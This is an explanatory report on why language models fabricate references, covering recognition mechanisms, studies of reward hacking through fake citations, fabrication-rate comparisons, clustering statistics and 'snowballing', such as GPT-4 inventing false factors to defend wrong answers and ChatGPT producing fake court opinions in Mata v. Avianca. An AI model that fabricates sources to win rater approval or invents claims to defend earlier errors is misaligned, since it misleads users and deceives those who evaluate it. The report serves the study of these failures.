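Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that declining to answer is the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The model's internal activity contains patterns, called features, that correspond to concepts. Features that mark the text as a conversation with an assistant activate others that correspond to being unable to answer. When a familiar name appears, its features suppress the "unable to answer" features, and the model answers.

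In one example, the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. A reference combining that title with Karpathy's name would be chimeric. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined. VentureBeat describes the error as a misfire, in which the model recognises a name but lacks the specific knowledge needed to answer.

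If recognition works as Anthropic describes, a model should be most likely to fabricate a reference when it recognizes a name but lacks the details. The risk should be fairly low for names it never saw in training and for works it has memorized, so fabrication should not rise steadily with obscurity.

Ferrando and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) had already found a similar mechanism. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, and found some that indicate whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. By adjusting these components, they could make the model refuse questions about people it recognised, or invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the components in a base model, but adjusting them also changed when the chat version refused, so they conclude that chat training probably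 reused an existing mechanism.

Neither study tested lists of references, and Anthropic's researchers say they presented cases where their method worked. Applying the findings about names to reading lists is therefore a plausible guess. A request for ten papers on machine learning in radiology mentions nothing unfamiliar, so the topic could suppress the default even if the model has memorised only two such papers.

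Models also do badly when asked directly whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues showed thirteen models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time. The average accuracy was 38%, and twelve of the thirteen scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so something in the test probably biased them toward wrong answers. For example, the valid references may have been unusually hard to recognise if they came from those that the software had flagged and people had later traced. The result is weak evidence that models can't recognise fabrications, but it gives no reason to trust them as checkers.

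### Rewards for guessing

The third explanation is about what developers reward. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a guess has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

"I don't know" scores 0, so a guess is better however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

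$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, an error costs 9 points. A guess with a 5% chance of being right would then average −8.5 points, instead of +0.05 under ordinary grading.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The scoring guide for the tenth, WildBench, may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. The argument that such grading encourages models to guess is based on incentives, not on training experiments, and most of these benchmarks don't ask for references.

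*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the idea to references more directly. During later training, people or other models rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that rate highly. A rater who doesn't look up a fabricated reference has no reason to rate it below a real one.

Raters can remove the incentive to fabricate references by checking enough of them. Suppose a fabricated reference earns 1 point if the rater doesn't check it and loses $c$ points if the rater does, and the rater checks with probability $q$. The average reward is $(1-q) - qc$, which is positive whenever $q$ is below $1/(1+c)$. Even if the penalty is nine times the reward, the average reward for fabricating is positive unless raters check at least one reference in ten.

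The study also proposes a way to separate the effect of rewards from that of missing knowledge. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, fabrication should depend only on how hard a reference is to produce. To test this, the design follows the same base models through successive stages of training and includes requests for obscure but real works, for which a model could in principle give a correct reference but probably hasn't memorised one. If models fabricated more of these references after training on ratings, the rewards would be a likely cause, since that training adds little bibliographic knowledge.

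*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that later training matters. It compares older and newer open models on research-level mathematics without internet access. The 2026 versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen cite far more works than the 2025 versions. The number of fabricated references per answer rose in all four pairs of models, and several-fold in three of them, even where the share of references that were fabricated did not rise.

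The suggested explanation is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so without the tools the models keep citing and fill in the references from memory. This is a conjecture, and raters who prefer answers with more references could have produced the same change. Either way, a newer model can have learned more and still fabricate more references per answer.

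### How often current models fabricate references

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) is the most recent broad comparison of models without search. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every field checked.

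Only two of the 26 models declined a substantial share of the requests. One was Claude Opus 4.8, which had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but answered only about half the time. If that rate counts all its responses, including refusals, about a fifth of the references it gave were fabricated. Its rate is low partly because it left references out, so a model can do this, but the other 24 rarely did.

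Search changes the picture, but the size of the effect depends on how the model gets its results:

| Source of the references | Models | What counts as an error | Error rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, biomedicine | Five released in 2026 | Response with a fabricated reference | 35.3% | *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* |
| Memory, computer science | Thirteen from 2024 and 2025 | Reference without a matching title | 14–95% | Xu and colleagues |
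| Web search | Ten commercial systems | Web address that probably never existed | 3–13% | Rao and colleagues |
| Records supplied in the prompt | Several, including Claude Haiku 4.5 | Citation that matches no supplied record | At most 1.2% | *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) |

The rows measure different things, so the differences between them are only a rough guide. The last row is the easiest case, because the models only had to choose from papers they were given.

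Xu and colleagues also tested their thirteen models with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The average fabrication rate was 55% with both on and 53% with both off. This probably shows little about search itself, because the researchers used an intermediary service's settings, which may not have given the models the search tools their developers provide.

More searching doesn't guarantee better references. Rao and colleagues tested two deep research agents, which carry out many searches and write long reports, and found that 10.7% of the agents' web addresses had probably never existed. The figure for eight models with ordinary search was 4.8%. Nearly all of the difference came from Google's agent, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's was at 3.5%.

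Some models, but not all, can also learn from a failed check. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, sometimes through fourteen rounds of correction.

When models can search and have a specific, real paper to describe, they omit details more often than they invent them. In the bibliographic entries that Rao and Callison-Burch collected, 10.1% of fields were missing and 1.8% were fabricated. An entry with no issue number still looks acceptable, but a missing reference in a list of ten is more noticeable.

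### What the explanations predict for several references

If missing knowledge is the main cause of fabrication, references in the same answer will tend to fail together because they share a topic and often a publication period. A request for recent work on an obscure subject puts every reference at risk. But once we know the topic and dates, finding one fabricated reference should tell us little more about whether the next is fabricated.

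If failed recognition is the cause, a model should tend either to refuse and give no references or to write a full list in which any reference may be invented. In Anthropic's account, a familiar name in the request can suppress the model's default of declining to answer before the model has written anything. A model might still stop partway through, for example after two real papers, but the experiments on names don't show whether the default can return once the model has started answering.

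Rewarding guesses should raise the fabrication rate in everything a model writes from memory, so documents written with the worst models would contain the most fabrications. Penalties could also produce clusters within an answer if raters mark it down equally for one fabricated reference or five, because fabrications after the first wouldn't lower the score further. Penalizing each fabricated reference separately would preserve the incentive to stop.

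None of these explanations requires one fabrication to cause another, but missing knowledge can make it look as though one did. If a model tends to list the best-known papers first, its real references will be near the top and its fabrications will be grouped near the end, where its knowledge has run out. The relative risk for consecutive references would then be high even if no reference had influenced the next. The ten fabrications in ChatGPT-5's cardiology lists, which all came after the eleventh reference, could have arisen this way.

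## Can shared causes produce clusters without one error causing another?

Shared causes can produce clusters on their own, but you can't tell from the number of errors per document whether they did. Statisticians met this problem a century ago in records of accidents and disease. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) studied accidents among 584 workers who made high-explosive shells. If the accidents had happened at random, about 379 workers would have had none and 42 would have had two or more. In fact, 397 had none and 54 had two or more, so the accidents clustered.

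One accident may have made a worker more likely to have another, for instance by causing a lasting injury. Or some workers may have been more accident-prone from the start. Greenwood and Yule expected that "in reality both factors would be involved". They tried a formula in which a worker's first accident raised the chance of further ones. It predicted 403 workers with no accidents, 125 with one and 44 with two, close to the actual 397, 133 and 47. But they didn't take the fit as evidence for the assumption, and they rejected the formula because it also implied that each accident made the other workers safer.

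### The same counts from opposite assumptions

Later statisticians called the two explanations true contagion, where one event raises the chance of the next, and apparent contagion, where the risks were unequal from the start. For fabricated references, true contagion means that one error makes another more likely, and apparent contagion means that the errors share a cause. *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016) reports that Greenwood and Yule started from unequal risks, while Eggenberger and Pólya, in 1923, started from contagion. Both pairs arrived at the same distribution of counts, as the mathematician William Feller stressed in 1943.

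Pólya's model of contagion is an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds two red balls, for fabricated references, and eight white ones, for real references. After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn along with another of the same colour. The first reference has a 20% chance of being fabricated. The second has a 3 in 11 chance (27%) after a fabrication and a 2 in 11 chance (18%) after a real reference. In general, after $n$ references of which $k$ were fabricated,

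$$P(\text{next is fabricated}) = \frac{2+k}{10+n}$$

In another model, no reference influences any other. Each document has its own fixed fabrication rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution with an average of 20%. A reader who checks a document's references one by one gradually learns about that document's rate. With the right beta distribution, the reader's best estimate of the chance that the next reference is fabricated follows exactly the same formula as in the urn. The risk itself changes in the urn, whereas here it stays fixed and only the reader's knowledge of it changes. Any given sequence of real and fabricated references has the same probability under either model, so no amount of data on finished lists could show which model produced them.

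We can't tell from the counts in the biomedical audit whether one fabrication led to another. The audit found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers, and 246 of those papers had three or more. Suppose only 5,190 of the 2.47 million papers were ever at risk, perhaps because their authors pasted in AI-written references without checking them, and the fabrications fell on those papers at random. About 2,810 papers would be affected, and about 231 would have three or more fabrications. Now suppose instead that all papers had the same small chance of a first fabrication, and each fabrication had a 31% chance of leading to another. This also gives 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers, with three or more in about 262 of them. Both models are too simple, since neither would produce a paper with 18 fabrications, but they fit these counts about equally well.

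The distinction between true and apparent contagion matters when deciding whether deleting a fabricated reference will make the model's next references more reliable. Coly and colleagues call it a false distinction, which is reasonable when choosing a distribution to fit to data.

### Evidence that can separate them

The order of references sometimes helps distinguish a shared cause from one error causing another. If a document has a fixed fabrication rate, the reference right after a fabrication is no more likely to be fabricated than one ten places later. So if the risk is highest just after a fabrication and then fades, the rate isn't fixed. But the rate could still change along the list without one error causing another, for example if the model runs out of real papers it can cite correctly. One error can also make others more likely without leaving any trace in the order, as in Pólya's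 urn.

Repeated generation is more informative. If the same model answers the same prompt many times, the topic, the model and the wording stay fixed, so they can't explain why one list has more fabrications than another. Suppose a model writes lists of 30 references on a topic where 28% of its references are fabricated. The average is 8.4 fabrications per list, and the variance of the number per list is

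$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

where $n$ is the length of the list, $p$ is the fabrication rate and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation between references in the same list. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.5. If $\rho$ is 0.09, the variance is 3.6 times as large and the standard deviation is 4.7. A few dozen lists would be enough to tell these apart.

Some shared causes arise only while the model is writing, though. A random choice of words early on could lead one list towards a famous subtopic and another towards an obscure one. The number of fabricated references would then vary more between lists than if errors were independent, even if no fabrication had led to another.

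The most direct way to test whether one error causes another is to start each list with a randomly chosen real or fabricated reference, then let the model continue. Because the choice is random, the two groups of lists don't otherwise differ systematically in topic or anything else, so any difference in the later references must come from the first one. Researchers can't do this with published papers, so the best evidence on dependence comes from experiments on models.

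### Two topics and no influence

One experiment suggests how much clustering a difference in topic can produce. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders. The model fabricated 4 of 68 references on major depressive disorder (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%).

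Suppose half of a collection of documents are on a familiar topic with a 6% fabrication rate and half are on a less familiar one with a 28% rate. Within each topic, every reference is independent of the others. The chance of a fabrication after a fabrication is

$$\frac{0.06^2 + 0.28^2}{0.06 + 0.28} \approx 24\%$$

and after a real reference it is

$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.06 + 0.72 \times 0.28}{0.94 + 0.72} \approx 16\%$$

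This gives a relative risk of about 1.55 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.09, even though no reference has influenced any other. A fabrication is evidence that the document is on the less familiar topic. The probability of that is 82% after one fabrication, compared with 43% after one real reference.

The six actual reviews give a similar result. If the references within each review are in random order, the chance that a reference is fabricated is 27% when the one before it is fabricated and 18% when the one before it is real, a relative risk of 1.5.

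But the experiment can't show that topic was the cause, because Linardon and colleagues generated only one review per prompt. A review could contain many fabrications because its topic was difficult or because early errors led to more. Their test for differences between disorders gave a p-value of 0.001, but it treated all 176 references as independent. If references in the same review had an intraclass correlation of 0.09 for reasons unrelated to the topic, the test statistic would shrink from 13.7 to about 3.8, and the p-value would rise to about 0.15.

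Fabrication rates in the individual reviews don't consistently follow familiarity either. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. For binge eating disorder, 11 of 24 references in the digital treatment review were fabricated, compared with 6 of 36 in the overview. For body dysmorphic disorder, the digital treatment review had a slightly lower rate than the overview despite having the fewest trials to draw on, with 4 of 17 references fabricated compared with 10 of 31. With only one review of each kind per disorder, this could easily be chance.

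### Field and model

Larger tests show more clearly that the fabrication rate depends on the subject. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and collected about 8,000 references per field. DeepSeek, the most accurate model overall, fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in a catch-all category called "Other Computer Science". The average rate across all the models ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries.

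Each prompt also named an example paper from the field, which could act as a shared cause. Grok 4 fabricated every reference it gave in artificial intelligence, and it pieced most of them together from the example in the prompt. That cluster reflects how one model responded to one kind of prompt rather than how hard the field is.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models and also found differences between fields. The share of references with no confirmed match was 27% in language technology and AI, 39% in biomedicine, 42% in climate and environmental science and 50% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that this reflects the training data, since most AI papers are free online and most structural engineering papers require a subscription. These figures overstate fabrication, because the closest match fell just short of the threshold for 58% of the unconfirmed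 references, and most of those are probably real works with metadata errors.

The prompt's wording also mattered. All ten models did worse when Naser's prompt asked for "recent and influential" references than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. The reported rates of 74% and 55% can't both be right if the overall rate is 42%, as also reported, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

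Rates differ even more between models than between fields, ranging from 14% to 95% in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues. In neurocritical care, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated. Model and field also interact. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22% overall in the computer science benchmark but 97% in digital libraries. In hardware architecture, DeepSeek's rate was 9% and Grok 4's was 99%.

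These rates make it possible to calculate how much clustering each difference would cause by itself. If every document has one fixed rate and its references are otherwise independent, the intraclass correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the rates}}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average rate. The table assumes that each topic, field or model is equally common.

| What differs between documents | Fabrication rates | Relative risk | Intraclass correlation |
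|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar or less familiar disorder, Linardon and colleagues | 6% and 28% | 1.55 | 0.09 |
| 40 fields, Xu and colleagues | 29–80% | 1.15 | 0.07 |
| 13 models, Xu and colleagues | 14–95% | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Four fields, Naser | 27–50% | 1.08 | 0.03 |
| Ten models, Naser | 11–57% | 1.21 | 0.08 |

In both benchmarks, the choice of model would cause more clustering than the choice of field. All the relative risks are modest, partly because fabrications are common in these tests. If half of all references are fabricated, knowing that one is fabricated can at most double the probability that another is. Differences of this size between models or fields are far too small to explain the clustering in published papers, where fabrications share a paper hundreds of times more often than chance predicts.

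### Did AI supply the references, and did anyone check them?

Independent errors can end up strongly clustered if some authors check their references and others don't. Suppose all authors get their references from the same model, and each reference has an independent 20% chance of being fabricated. If nobody checks, a reference is as likely to be fabricated after a real one as after a fabricated one, so the relative risk is 1. If 95% of authors look up every reference and replace the false ones, only 1% of the references in the finished papers are fabricated. These are all in unchecked papers, so the chance of another fabrication after the first is still 20%. After a real reference it is only 0.8%, so the relative risk is about 25. If 99% of authors check, it is about 125.

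Careful authors thus make fabrications rarer but leave the remaining ones more clustered. The arithmetic is the same if the 95% never take references from AI. This probably explains much of why clustering is so much stronger in published papers than we would expect from topic or model alone.

The evidence on who uses AI is indirect. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of abstracts and found that arXiv subfields with more AI-like abstracts had higher rates of unmatched references. The correlation was 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with more AI-like writing also had more unmatched references.

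However, a paper can have an AI-like abstract even if AI didn't write its reference list. Of the 94 researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 75 used AI. All but one of those 75 used it to polish their text, but only 13 said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. AI-like writing is therefore a weak sign that a researcher cited AI-suggested papers unread, and the true link between AI-supplied references and fabrication could be much stronger than 0.44.

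Of the 94 survey respondents, 39 said they paste in reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 reviewers, 23 said they don't examine reference lists thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. People tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, so their real habits may be worse. The survey didn't look at anyone's reference lists, so it can't show that people who skip checks publish more fabrications.

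Zhao and colleagues come closer to testing this. They compared papers containing unmatched references with other papers from the same field and period, and counted how many papers the last author had published before 2023. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of unmatched references than papers by large teams.

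Experienced researchers may recognise that a cited paper in their field doesn't exist, and a large team has more people who might notice. Or inexperienced and solo authors may rely on AI more. Either would be a shared cause, and it can affect several papers by the same person. By 2025, researchers with affected papers on SSRN had increased their output about three times as much as the comparison group.

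Editors and reviewers provide another check, but the evidence on how well it works seems contradictory. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a co-founder of Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, says the software flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work. But when Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, they found that 85% of the hallucinated references remained.

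These findings are compatible if editors mostly reject whole manuscripts instead of correcting references. Naddaf and Quill report that Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. Each rejection removes every fabrication in the manuscript. The bioRxiv comparison couldn't show the effect of these rejections, because it included only papers that journals accepted.

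### Formatting tools and paper mills

Some shared causes arise after an author has chosen the references. Naddaf and Quill describe authors who ask a language model to format their reference list and don't notice that it has reworded titles, changed DOIs or added works that don't exist. Springer Nature's head of research integrity told them about cases where authors could trace the errors to a translation tool and show that the rest of the paper was sound. Such a tool processes the whole list, so it could damage many references in a paper whose author had read every source.

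Paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of manuscripts, are a less innocent possible cause. A mill that produces papers with a language model has little reason to check references, and the same careless process would affect every paper it sells. Naddaf and Quill say that a fabricated reference can be a sign that the whole paper is fake, but that nobody knows how much mills contribute. Papers with mostly invented references are scarce, which puts some limit on how much the crudest mills could contribute, but this is little evidence about mills that mix a few fabrications into an otherwise real list.

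### Copying from earlier lists

Fabricated references can also spread from one paper to another. The main example in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) is a non-existent paper on education with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out, though Tay warns that these papers come from poor sources and their dates may be wrong.

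When Google Scholar finds a reference that matches no document in its index, it may create a record for the work based on the reference alone. The next author sees the record, assumes that the paper exists and cites it, which makes the record look more credible. AI with web search can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it.

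Authors copied references long before this. Tay mentions a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it, and that most of the others probably copy the reference from someone else's list.

The distinction between true and apparent contagion applies to papers as well as references. Sixteen papers give the same wrong title for AugMix, and Xu and colleagues found that the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, gives it too. All sixteen groups of authors could have got the title there independently, even though they seem to have copied one another. The researchers found true contagion in another case, where they could trace an error from a prominent paper into later papers that had copied it.

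An author who copies ten references from the introduction of an AI-written paper may copy several fabrications, and the new paper will then contain a cluster even if its author has never used a language model. Copying a single faulty reference adds only one error to each paper, so it raises the total without creating clusters within papers.

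## Does a model defend and extend what it has invented?

A model that has written something false may also write further falsehoods in the same answer to support it, which researchers call snowballing. Most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, puzzles and general facts, so it may not fully apply to references.

### False reasons for wrong answers

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

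- Is this number prime? Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did this US state ever have a senator who attended this college? The answer was always no.
- Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer was always no.

To justify a wrong answer to these questions, a model has to invent something, such as a factor of a prime number. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and both gave a justification every time. The researchers then asked about each false claim in a new session. GPT-4 had written that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is actually 9685), but in the new session it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. It had also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked again it answered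 that Hale went to Bowdoin College.

Overall, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their first answer, not because they lacked the knowledge.

| Questions | Model | Wrong when answering directly | False claims recognised separately | Wrong when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
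| Prime numbers | ChatGPT | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| Prime numbers | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 30.6% | 68.6% | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |

The recognition rates may be somewhat too high. The researchers asked only about false claims, so a model that tended to answer no would have scored well without knowing much. That tendency can't fully explain the rates, since ChatGPT accepted most of its false factors.

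The error rates are a poor measure of general ability, because every question in a set had the same right answer. When the researchers repeated the test in March 2024, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong. A model that always answered no would have got all 500 wrong.

### How one early word leads to a false explanation

The example of 9677 shows how a model can reach a false claim through a series of likely words:

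1. The reply starts with yes or no, as 96% of GPT-4's replies and 98% of ChatGPT's did. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, which isn't enough to work out whether a large number is prime, so the first word is a guess. Only about 11% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so "no" is usually a good guess.
2. The word "No" is now part of the input for everything that follows. In ordinary text an explanation comes next, and the usual way to explain why a number isn't prime is to give its factors.
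3. After "It can be factored into", nearly every likely continuation is a pair of numbers. A prime has no such pair, so any pair the model picks is wrong.

Sun and colleagues describe the effect in terms of associations: a false premise in the text strengthens the association with a false continuation.

The model could still take back its first answer, and GPT-4 occasionally did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models seldom learn to do this because finished texts don't show the mistakes their authors corrected. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found some support for this by counting words such as "wait" and "however" in chatbot training data. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170.

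### What reduced snowballing in 2023

Asking the models to think step by step before answering worked well on the original questions. Out of 1,500 GPT-4 answers, the number containing a claim that GPT-4 separately labelled false fell from 1,086 to 55. But almost all of its remaining errors still snowballed, as 55 of the 58 wrong answers contained such a claim.

The improvement didn't carry over to harder questions or to every model. Zhang and colleagues (2024) put three problems into each question, for example asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. Even with the step-by-step instruction, ChatGPT got 60% of these wrong and GPT-4 57%, often because they went back to answering before reasoning. Llama 2 70B, an open model, got 67% of the original questions wrong with or without the instruction.

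Changing how the models picked tokens made little difference. Making the choice more random changed the error rates of ChatGPT and GPT-4 by less than two percentage points. Llama 2's error rate stayed at 67% with beam search, which keeps several partial answers going and chooses the most probable one at the end.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models are trained to reason before they answer, so their first word doesn't have to commit them to an answer. This makes the initial error much rarer. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) used problems that, like the flight questions, require following a chain of links. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning broke down as soon as the chain had more than one link, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had an error rate of a few percent.

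Reasoning models are also better at correcting errors in their own text. Tsui placed the same error, usually in a maths problem, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 models without reasoning were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. The gap was small in reasoning models, and sometimes reversed. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap in the models without reasoning.

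Tsui planted those errors. When models saw their own errors presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3–10.8%, far below the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues' questions led to false claims that are easy to check in isolation, so their recognition rates probably aren't typical of language model errors.

Reasoning helps less if the model settles on an answer too early. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Nine of the ten correct replies came when the model reasoned first, but even then it recommended walking at least 85% of the time. The test covered only one model and one question.

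*TuringSpace* (2026) found similar behaviour in open models that reason at length about visual puzzles. A wrong belief usually formed in the first few steps, and the later reasoning reinforced it. In one puzzle, a model correctly calculated where a falling block would land, but then submitted the position it had chosen at the start.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested the effect of a model's commitment to an answer by changing that commitment directly. In five small models without special training in reasoning, they found patterns of internal activity that usually predicted the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing this activity towards the wrong answer often changed the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one. In one case it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This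 is better causal evidence than the 2023 experiments provided, because the researchers changed only the commitment, not the question.

The same intervention seldom changed a reasoning model's answers. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) got stronger effects in *Therefore I am. I Think*, where reasoning models were deciding whether to use a tool. Their intervention reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

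These results are consistent if reasoning helps only until the model commits to an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found such a point when gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, solved maths problems. The model considered different answers before it, and later steps had almost no influence on the result. Snowballing can therefore still happen in reasoning models, but it is less common when they check their first idea before settling on it.

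Reasoning is also less useful for recalling facts than for arithmetic. A model can test whether 13 divides 9677 by doing the division, but it can't work out who wrote a paper it never memorised. On factual questions, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that reasoning corrected some wrong answers and overturned some right ones.

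### Commitment inside one reference

A model writes a reference field by field, and each field becomes part of the input for the next. If the title comes first, the probability of the whole reference is

$$P(\text{title}) \times P(\text{authors} \mid \text{title}) \times P(\text{venue} \mid \text{title, authors}) \times P(\text{DOI} \mid \text{title, authors, venue})$$

If no paper has the title a model has generated, no list of authors can be correct. The model still tends to pick names that suit the subject, then a journal that suits both, and then a DOI that suits the journal. Many citation styles put the authors first, so the model tends to pick a title that fits them instead.

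A reference has no place to express doubt that the work exists, and language models are much more likely to go along with an invention when the wording assumes it exists. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. Some were names of conferences, festivals and creative works. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b failed to express doubt about only 5% of these names when asked whether they existed, but about 80% when asked where the event or work was located. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model, the figures were 9% and 28%.

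In that experiment, the user supplied the false premise. A title the model has just invented might work the same way. This is only a guess, but it seems reasonable because both are text in the model's input.

One fabrication that İlter found shows how the fields of a reference can match one another without matching any real work. It resembles a 2022 paper about moral biases in language models by Schramowski and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The fabricated version has a different title and changes two authors' names, from Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen to Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen. It also names a different journal, *Patterns*, and gives a DOI of the kind that journal uses.

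Other fabrications are less consistent. İlter found an entry for CodeMixBench, a real benchmark, with the right preprint identifier but an altered title, two added authors and the wrong conference. A model may have memorised one field well enough to get it right even after inventing the others. A person could have made either entry, so they only illustrate what commitment would look like.

Agreement between a reference's fields makes a fabrication harder to spot, but it doesn't create a cluster, because a reference with an invented title, authors and DOI still counts as one fabrication.

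### Invented studies that lead to more inventions

An invented study can lead to further errors if the model keeps writing about it. A literature review might summarise the study's results, describe a follow-up by the same authors and mention a critic who disagreed. The follow-up can't exist if the original study doesn't, so the model has to invent a reference for it or misdescribe a real paper.

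*MM-Snowball* (2026) tests this kind of elaboration in conversations about images. The third turn introduces a false premise, and later questions ask for causes or comparisons based on it. Models tended to stay consistent with the false conversation instead of the image, and gave answers that followed logically from the premise but had no basis in fact.

Repeated names in a reference list could be a sign of elaboration. In one of İlter's surveys, two invented co-authors were added to the CodeMixBench entry and also appear on an untraceable paper about machine translation. In another survey, all four fabricated references name the same journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. This may happen because names already in the text become more likely to appear again. But the same prompt or the same careless author could also have produced the repetition.

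The court record in Mata v. Avianca shows a chatbot elaborating on its inventions at much greater length. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), ChatGPT fabricated cases that the lawyer Steven Schwartz cited in a March 2023 filing. Neither the opposing lawyers nor the court could find them, so the court demanded copies of nine decisions. Schwartz's side submitted what looked like the text of eight. Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) lists six fake opinions, each falsely naming a judge as its author.

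ChatGPT had backed up its invented cases by supplying opinions for them. Schwartz had searched for the full text of one opinion, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and couldn't find it, but he told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up."

The Varghese opinion looks real at first. It names three real appeals judges, although one sits on a different court, and its docket number is a real one from an unrelated case. But the story makes little sense. It begins with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. ChatGPT kept presenting the case as real but gave inconsistent facts about it.

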